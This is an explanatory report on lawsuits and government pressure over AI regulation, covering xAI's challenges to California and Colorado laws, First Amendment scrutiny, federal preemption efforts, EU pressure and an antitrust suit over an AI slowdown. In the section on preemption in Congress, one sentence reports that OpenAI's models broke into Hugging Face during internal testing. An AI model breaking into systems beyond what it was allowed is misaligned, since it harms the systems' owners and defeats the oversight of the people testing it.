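A company challenging an AI law usually seeks a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends enforcement of the law while the case is decided. To get one, the company generally has to show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that a pause is fair and in the public interest. An appeals court can also suspend a law while it considers an appeal.

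Lawsuits can delay a law, as happened with SB 261, California's climate-risk law. It requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report their financial risks from climate change. Business groups sued in 2024, and a district judge refused an injunction in August 2025. That November, weeks before the January deadline, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, suspended the law during the appeal (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted*, 2025).

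The court gave no reasons. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025) pointed out that it was therefore unclear whether the judges expected the business groups to win or merely thought a pause was fairer. The court's explanation came almost a year later and favoured the companies, but they would not have had to report during that time even if it had gone against them.

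A government can also promise not to enforce a law while a case is pending, so that neither side needs an urgent hearing. xAI got such a promise in Colorado. *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026) reported that xAI complained California had not properly said whether it planned to enforce AB 2013.

Lawsuits cost states money too. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a non-profit that backed California in court, warned in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably".

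Legislators may also avoid rules that are likely to be challenged in court. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) advise legislators to demand facts rather than judgements and to tie disclosures to a company's products. The advice is sensible, but legislatures that follow it may stop asking companies what they think could go wrong.

Suing late can hurt a company's chances of blocking a law. In Minnesota, xAI sued five days before the law took effect and requested emergency relief two days after suing. The judge refused because xAI had waited so long, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In September the judge also refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had not acted promptly and had not shown irreparable harm. The company has appealed.

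### xAI v. Bonta

Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, and whether they contain copyrighted, personal or synthetic data. The law applies to developers of any size and to models released since 2022. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

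xAI sued on 29 December 2025, fifteen months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect. It made three main claims.

xAI argued that a California law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok. It also said the law was partly an attempt to influence Grok's opinions by exposing supposedly biased data.

xAI's takings claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that trade secrets can count as property. Whether a disclosure law takes that property depends largely on whether the owner could reasonably expect secrecy when it developed the information. The law reaches back to 2022, which helps xAI because a company could not have known then that it would have to disclose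 anything.

But xAI also has to show that a general summary would reveal something valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without apparent difficulty, and xAI has posted one that names broad groups of data, such as public internet data. In its reply brief on appeal, xAI argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect.

The vagueness claim comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires a law to be clear enough that people know what it requires and officials cannot enforce it arbitrarily. xAI objected that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point" and that its list of topics is open-ended.

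Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March. He criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes his order at length.

On vagueness, Bernal observed that xAI seemed to use the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. The phrase "high-level summary" might be unclear on its own, but a precise list of contents follows it. Until the parties had produced more evidence, he left open some questions, such as whether data for "training" differs from data for "development".

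On speech, he found that the summaries probably help people choose between AI products. He saw nothing in the law meant to shape what models say. The passage about bias that xAI relied on came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator.

The decision was only a partial victory for California. Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on its free speech claim, since evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the state demands more than it needs.

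xAI appealed, and three Ninth Circuit judges heard the case on 18 November. They appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure rules on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. By 28 November the court had not published a decision, and Bernal had paused his own proceedings to wait for one. AB 2013 remains in force, so the suit has not delayed it at all.

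### Three levels of scrutiny

A disclosure law is easier or harder for a state to defend depending on which of three standards the judges apply. Two are named after Supreme Court cases, *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. The effects on the frontier laws in this table are predictions.

| Standard | What the state must show | Probable effect on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | Most duties survive, though opinions about risk may not count as factual |
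| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary | Most duties probably survive, but the states need evidence that each disclosure is useful |
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Duties to publish frameworks and risk assessments are in serious danger |

Strict scrutiny is the default when a government dictates what someone must say. The two easier standards apply only to commercial speech. Advertising is the clearest example, but courts often count other information that buyers or investors use. California wants *Zauderer* review for AB 2013, and xAI wants strict scrutiny. Bernal chose the middle standard because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements.

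The "uncontroversial" requirement has become harder to meet. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe later rulings that rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts also disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a developer could make the same argument against a duty to report on that risk.

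The Ninth Circuit has already blocked laws that required companies to give opinions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* describes how, in 2024, Musk's social media company X defeated a California law requiring it to report how its terms of service dealt with hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The judges suggested that a state could still require a platform to disclose its existing moderation policies. The court also blocked a requirement that businesses report on the risks their online services pose to children, because it forced them to give opinions about harmful content.

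In August 2025, however, the same court upheld Oregon's requirement that drug companies disclose internal pricing information, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. It treated the disclosure as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.

### What the climate ruling means for frontier laws

The nearest precedent is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit's ruling of 9 November 2026 on California's climate laws. The court found that California could probably enforce some of the duties in those laws but probably not others.

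Companies must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The Ninth Circuit called this reporting commercial speech because the figures are facts about the company that matter to investors. It compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The rule passed intermediate scrutiny, partly because studies showed that such reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

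The court found that emissions by suppliers and customers were too remote from a company's own business for disclosing them to count as commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny and the rule failed. SB 261's requirement for climate-risk reports also failed, because the reports demand subjective, forward-looking judgements on a politically contested issue. The court thought the state could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead, according to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026).

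If the courts treat AI in the same way, the frontier laws' duties to disclose facts look fairly safe from challenge. A transparency report must state facts such as a model's release date and intended uses, which resemble a company's figures for its own emissions. The duty to publish a safety framework is also reasonably defensible, because a developer mostly has to describe its own policies.

Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are the part most vulnerable to legal challenge. They require a developer to judge how its model might contribute to mass deaths or enormous damage, which makes them much more like a climate-risk report. A state could answer that the risk comes from the developer's own product, not a supplier's, and that preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing investors. It could also argue that voluntary disclosure is no substitute, because several developers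 have weakened their voluntary pledges. These are good arguments, but few laws survive strict scrutiny.

States can therefore easily defend a requirement to list a model's release date and languages, but that information is of little use in judging how dangerous the model is. An honest assessment of how the model could help someone build a weapon is far more useful to the public, but a court is more likely to block a law that requires one.

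A law that keeps reports confidential can still be challenged as compelled speech. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53's redactions for trade secrets make a takings claim harder to win. But a confidential incident report informs neither buyers nor investors, so it is harder to argue that the report is commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit treated the child-safety reports as compelled speech even though they were also confidential. A state would have to argue that an incident report is closer to the factual records that regulators routinely demand.

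The annual audit in Illinois is probably easier to defend, since hiring an auditor is mainly conduct rather than speech. However, much of the auditor's job is to check whether the developer followed its own framework. If a court struck down the duty to write and publish frameworks, developers would have no required framework to follow, and the audit would lose most of its purpose.

When a court strikes down one clause of a law, the rest stays in force only if it can stand without that clause, a test called severability. The Ninth Circuit sent the severability question about the emissions law back to the district court, even though the law says its parts are severable.

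The precedent is still fragile because the ruling was preliminary and one of the three judges dissented in part. That judge, Mark Bennett, would have blocked all the emissions reporting, since in his view information does not become commercial speech just because investors may find it useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). If the Supreme Court took up the case and agreed with him, even factual AI disclosures would be at risk.

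Unless the Supreme Court rules on the case, a defeat for California would do less damage than Transformer's headline suggests. Ninth Circuit rulings bind federal courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, where judges could find them persuasive or ignore them. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined a brief against xAI, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" but that a loss for California could have enormous consequences.

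### xAI v. Weiser

On 9 April 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the state's 2024 AI Act. The act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats protected groups. Violations carried penalties of up to $20,000 each. The state had already postponed the act's start date to 30 June.

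Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) sets out four claims:

- Free speech: the act would force xAI to change Grok's training and answers to match Colorado's views on contested subjects, and to publish its methods for reducing bias.
- Dormant Commerce Clause: the act would regulate development outside Colorado, where xAI has no offices.
- Vagueness: key terms were undefined and left for the attorney general to settle later.
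- Equal protection: the act forbade some unequal treatment but exempted treatment meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The speech claim went further than the one in California, because a duty to prevent discrimination could affect what Grok says and not only what xAI says about it. The vagueness claim was weaker than it sounds, because the act defined both "algorithmic discrimination" and "high-risk". But the definition of "high-risk" included systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision, and a company could fairly ask when a system becomes one.

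Under the dormant Commerce Clause, which courts infer from Congress's power over trade between the states, a state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders. Even a neutral law can fail the *Pike* balancing test if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. xAI argued that the act failed this test and also that it unlawfully controlled conduct in other states, because it applied if a system affected even one Colorado resident.

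The argument that a state law regulates conduct in other states has become difficult to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raised nearly all of those pigs outside the state. The district court in the climate case also dismissed a claim about conduct outside California early on, according to Mondaq. A developer that sells its model in a state would therefore struggle to escape that state's frontier law with this argument. A developer would have a better case if its model were trained and used entirely outside the state, particularly against SB 53, whose text has no territorial limit.

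### The federal intervention and the pause

On 24 April the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, as part of a federal campaign against state AI laws that also includes an AI Litigation Task Force. According to LawFuel, this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law. The department relied only on equal protection. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) explains that the department argued Colorado's act compelled and authorised discrimination by race, sex and other characteristics.

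That same day, xAI, the department and Weiser jointly asked the court to pause the case. Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules for it, according to StateScoop (2026). A magistrate judge approved the arrangement on 27 April. xAI did not have to request an injunction until 28 days after the final rules, and Weiser could not begin enforcement until 14 days after the court ruled on that request.

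Weiser had a practical reason to agree, since legislators were already planning to replace the act. But the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, objected that officials were again delaying protection from real harms, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the arrangement protected only xAI or every company. Weiser's own statement covered every company, so xAI's suit may have helped many that paid nothing towards it.

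The governor signed the replacement on 14 May, after it passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1. It dropped the duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) notes. That duty was the main target of both xAI and the Justice Department, so they got much of what they wanted without a ruling on any of their claims.

It is less clear whether the suit caused the repeal. The governor's working group had published its proposal on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued, and Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law* (2026) attributes the change to concern about compliance costs. But Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) notes that earlier attempts at reform had failed, and LawFuel says legislators sped up after the suit. Yet the pause may have reduced the pressure on them, because Weiser would not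 have enforced the old act on 30 June if their bill had failed.

The suit could still delay enforcement of the replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado adopted its final rules around 20 November, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), which adds that xAI may decide not to continue. If xAI asked for an injunction on the last possible day, about 18 December, and the judge took 47 days to decide, as Bernal did in California, the ruling would come on 3 February. Even if xAI lost, enforcement could begin on 17 February, nearly seven weeks after the replacement takes effect.

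### Challenging a decision in the EU

A provider in the EU would normally challenge a particular decision by the European Commission, such as a fine or the designation of its model as a systemic-risk model. It has two months, plus a short allowance for distance, to ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the decision. It could argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can also raise or lower fines imposed under the AI Act.

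A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision it challenges. The provider has to request a suspension separately and show that its case is serious, that waiting for the judgment would cause grave and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the public's. Such a request can still delay compliance. In September 2023, the General Court's president let Amazon postpone publishing an archive of its advertisements under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. The Court of Justice reversed that order six months later, in March 2024.

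### Protection of rights, or a reward for waiting?

The best argument for allowing these suits is that some harm cannot be undone. If a company has to publish a trade secret and wins its case two years later, its rivals will already know it. Judges also catch mistakes. California tried to make about 2,675 companies write climate-risk reports that it probably had no right to demand, according to the court's estimate in The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Without the injunction, those companies would have had to write the reports.

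One can accept this without accepting xAI's view of free speech. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech in court, supports relaxed review for laws that provide accurate information about commercial products. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that such laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

The opposing argument is that delay benefits a company even if it loses. A large developer can easily pay lawyers for a year, and nobody compensates the public afterwards for information it did not receive. Delay matters especially for frontier models because a developer can release several during a single appeal, and a safety report that arrives after its model has been replaced is of little use.

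There is no public evidence that xAI sued mainly to gain time. It published a training-data summary in California while fighting the law, and Sokhansanj thinks it is aiming its free-speech arguments more at appeals courts, where a win could limit disclosure laws well beyond AI. Such a win would be worth far more than a few months' delay to a company that dislikes these laws.

Courts can also limit what a company gains by waiting. The Minnesota judge held xAI's late filing against it. The Ninth Circuit blocked only parts of California's climate rules, and companies still had to file their first emissions reports the day after the ruling.

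## How are legal powers used against regulators and critics?

Legal powers can put pressure on regulators and critics even without a court ruling. A threat to withhold a grant, refuse a visa or demand years of documents burdens whoever receives it, even if a judge would later reject it. The US government has used such powers against states and European officials, and OpenAI has used one against nonprofit groups. Paying subscribers have also sued AI developers over an alleged agreement to slow down.

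### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for one "minimally burdensome" national standard and directs federal agencies to act against state laws until that standard exists. It singles out only Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, but it also requires the Commerce Department to look for laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. These could include the three frontier laws.

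An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, so it cannot preempt state law by itself. Only the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law, though federal agencies can sometimes do so with binding regulations, but only using powers Congress gave them.

Supporters of preemption accept that Trump's order is not enough by itself to preempt state AI laws. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said that preemption authority "ultimately lies" with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). The order also asks White House advisers to draft legislation, which would be unnecessary if the order were enough.

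The order therefore relies on things the executive branch can already do, such as suing states and attaching conditions to grants.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | The Justice Department's power to bring lawsuits | Created in January 2026; no court ruling by late November |
| List of "onerous" state laws | The president's authority over the Commerce Department | Due 11 March 2026; still stalled in May |
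| Conditions on broadband grants | Commerce's control of the grant programme | Due 11 March 2026; states were still waiting for full guidance on 30 September |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | The federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices | Due 11 March 2026; proposal opened for comment on 1 July |
| Federal Communications Commission disclosure standard | Whatever power Congress has given that agency | Not due until 90 days after the Commerce list; stalled in May |

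The Department of Justice's AI Litigation Task Force exists only to challenge state AI laws, according to the Attorney General's memo (*Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. The department joined xAI's case against Colorado in April, but the state replaced its law before a judge could rule on the federal arguments.

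The FTC argues that a state requires deception if it makes developers alter a model's truthful answers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the proposed wording, under which a law like Colorado's would therefore be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

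Even if the FTC adopts the statement, the statement would only describe how the agency reads a statute, and judges could disagree. The theory also has little bearing on frontier laws, since publishing a safety framework does not change a model's answers. A federal disclosure standard would threaten those laws more directly, but the order's timeline for that standard begins only when Commerce publishes its list, so a delay in the list also delays the standard.

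The administration has scrutinized developers as well as shielding them. In October 2026, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, privacy and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

### The broadband money

The funding threat has had the clearest effect, although nobody has defined which laws would trigger it. The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme has $42.45 billion to connect homes and businesses to the internet. More than $20 billion will be left after construction, partly because the administration cut costs. Trump's order denies this remainder to states with "onerous" AI laws, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

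In April 2026, some Missouri legislators hesitated over a bill to ensure that a person or company is always liable for harm caused by AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The state risked losing $900 million of a $1.7 billion allocation. Louisiana representatives pulled or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them that the White House opposed them. White House pressure worked in Louisiana, but the risk of losing funds may not have been the reason.

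In Utah, State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a frontier safety bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The White House told Utah senators in February that it opposed the bill, Axios reported. Fiefia withdrew it but plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

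Illinois enacted its frontier law seven months after the order, despite the threat. The threat seems to have worked best in Republican states, where legislators had both political and financial reasons to avoid a dispute with the president.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce agency that runs the BEAD programme, said in March that it was targeting only "a handful of states". In April, Senator Brian Schatz asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the standard was basically not to make AI policy at all. Lutnick answered that everyone should work together on best practices, and he expected a plan within two months (Broadband Breakfast, *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance 'Over the Next Two Months'*, 2026). Five months later, six senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment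 Funds*, 2026).

Senior House Democrats called any such condition "blatantly unlawful" in a letter described in Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). Their argument is substantial, because the Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to states to be clear, and Congress said nothing about AI laws when it created the programme in 2021. The administration could reply that the statute gives the agency some discretion over leftover money. Trump's order also requires the agency to explain how differing AI laws threaten the broadband programme, and that explanation would help connect the condition to the programme's purpose.

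A state would struggle to test any of this in court before the agency makes a final decision, so the delay has left the threat in place and made it harder to challenge. There is no evidence that officials intended this, and the agency says it needed time to review many comments.

### Preemption in Congress

Congress could preempt state AI laws, which the order cannot do, but its first two attempts failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters then tried unsuccessfully to add preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

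In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework recommending that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States would keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting children and consumers. In the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), one law professor said such a statute could also override parts of the AI law in Republican-led Texas.

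On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, the draft would bar states from regulating how developers build AI, while still letting them regulate how people use it. Trahan's office said this restriction would displace AB 2013, the California training-data law that xAI is fighting, and that the three frontier laws would be "federalized".

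The line between building and using AI matters for safety because models can cause harm while they are still being developed. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, before any release. A state rule about how developers test models would probably count as regulating development, so the draft would have barred it.

In exchange, the draft would set stricter federal duties than the states had. Large frontier developers would need an independent audit every six months and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for one violation in California. The transparency and audit duties would expire after three years, along with the bar on state laws, unless Congress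 renewed them.

The sponsors then split the draft to avoid sending one bill through as many as eight committees. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Eleven bills on other subjects cleared the House Science Committee that month, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

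Section 9(b) of that bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This is narrower than a bar on all rules about development, but those three areas cover most of what the frontier laws do. Accounts of the bill differ on the time limit. Fiefia criticised a three-year bar in the FRONTIER Act, while Saxena places that provision in the wider draft.

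The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, and Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it preempts only weaker state laws. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Under this approach, called floor preemption, federal law sets a minimum. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, as in the June draft, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. If Congress set a ceiling instead, federal law would override New York's shorter deadline. Even with a floor, it could be unclear which law is more protective. Illinois, for example, requires fewer audits than the June draft but has a shorter reporting deadline. The result could depend on whether courts compare whole laws or individual duties.

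The new majority may not be enough. Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, so they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, where they hold at least 259 seats. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

### The case for one national standard

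Frontier models suit national regulation better than most products do, because the harm from a cyberattack or a biological weapon would cross state borders. Federal agencies also have classified information about such threats that state offices lack. Fiefia opposes broad preemption but thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Some state technology laws conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the panel Keith covered that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while other rules restrict the personal information needed to do it. He warned that such conflicts cost small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. If states defined AI products differently, developers would face similar uncertainty.

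These are good reasons for Congress to pass a strong law, but weaker reasons to block state laws before it does, especially the three frontier laws, since a developer can already comply with all three. EPIC's Alan Butler, who spoke on the same panel, accepted the value of consistency but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI," so blocking state laws for even that long would be risky if the federal rules proved inadequate.

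### Pressure on the EU

The US government cannot preempt European law, but it can pressure European authorities not to enforce it. Most of this pressure since early 2025 has concerned the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition, and national taxes on digital services, though some has concerned the AI Act.

| Action | Target | Legal basis | Did it concern the AI Act? |
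|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional subpoenas, February 2025 | Eight technology companies | Congress's power to investigate | No, online speech rules |
| Letter about the Code of Practice, April 2025 | European Commission | None needed for a diplomatic request | Yes |
| Trade threats, August to December 2025 | The EU and European companies | Mainly US law on retaliation against unfair trade practices | Only as part of digital rules in general |
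| Visa bans, December 2025 | A former commissioner and four campaigners | The power to exclude foreigners on foreign policy grounds | No, mainly the Digital Services Act |

Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, could not compel the European Commission to hand anything over, so he subpoenaed companies such as Meta and Alphabet for their communications with foreign governments. Congress has a legitimate interest in whether European rules restrict what Americans can say online. But officials in Brussels now know that a frank letter to a company may end up in a congressional report.

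In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face restrictions in return, including the AI developer Mistral. The administration complained that European fines and rules fall mostly on American companies. This is partly because the largest platforms are American, but a rule can still be unfair if its thresholds single them out.

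The State Department imposed the visa bans a week later. One was on Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner responsible for both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The department objected to his role in the Digital Services Act. The other four people banned led groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, was living legally in the United States. He sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The bans could also discourage officials who work on AI, because those who expect to visit or work in the United States have a personal reason to avoid offending the US government.

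Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission in April 2025 to object to the draft Code of Practice under the AI Act. The Commission went ahead with both the Code and the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

The delay to the high-risk rules looks more like a concession to Washington, but the evidence is weak because the standards were late. If the EU had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would probably also have postponed the general-purpose duties, which fall most heavily on American frontier developers. The Commission also proposed the delay five days before Lutnick publicly linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules, although broader American pressure had begun much earlier.

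### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit groups

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it, NBC News reported. The groups included the Future of Life Institute, as well as Encode and the Midas Project, whose leaders later disputed OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework. OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from restructuring its business. In US civil cases, either side can demand relevant documents from people outside the case, who can object and ask a judge to decide.

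In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Encode's Nathan Calvin at his home. OpenAI asked about links to Musk, but it also requested documents about SB 53, a California bill that Encode was promoting and the legislature was still considering. The Midas Project's Tyler Johnston said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

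OpenAI's Jason Kwon said several groups had opposed its restructuring after Musk sued, and the company wanted to know who was funding them. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute years earlier. A company in a lawsuit with one of the world's richest people can reasonably ask whether he is paying its critics.

OpenAI's explanation does not account for everything it requested. Asking about Musk's donations would have addressed its concern about funding, but OpenAI also asked about Encode's work on SB 53, which had little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure. Encode and the Midas Project denied receiving money from Musk. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

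Calvin said that Encode refused to hand over documents about its advocacy and that OpenAI did not pursue them. California enacted SB 53 that September. The subpoenas burdened the groups. Even a successful objection takes a lawyer's time, and Johnston said that insurers had declined to cover the Midas Project because of the dispute. The subpoenas and their breadth are documented, but OpenAI denied the allegation that it meant to intimidate its critics.

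### The antitrust suit over slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow frontier development together so that safety work could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said they agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies in federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

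The plaintiffs argue that rivals illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes subscriptions less valuable. As evidence of earlier coordination, they cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs do not object if each company slows down on its own or if the companies ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

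The antitrust claim has a serious legal basis. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a pact to slow development can look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, which the association said would lead to dangerous buildings. The new complaint similarly argues that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

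The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement, and four executives can publicly support the same idea without having promised one another anything. The plaintiffs must also show that a slowdown harmed them. If they succeed, the sums could be large, because antitrust law triples damages. For example, if a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less, each subscriber would lose $1 a month and could claim $3. Ten million subscribers could then claim $360 million for one year.

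Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would be shielding themselves from competition.

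Other current and former officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. A 2014 federal policy on cybersecurity already allows companies to share technical details of threats and defences. Two developers could probably warn each other about a new way to break a model's safeguards, but the policy would give them much less protection if they agreed to delay their next models by six months.

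Nothing suggests that the plaintiffs are acting for anyone who opposes AI safety rules. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if companies control safety through private agreements. But the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, since company lawyers may advise against discussing the pace of development at all while it is pending. A developer that never wanted to slow down could also use the legal risk as an excuse. OpenAI would find that difficult, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said companies need not wait for an exemption or legislation to start.

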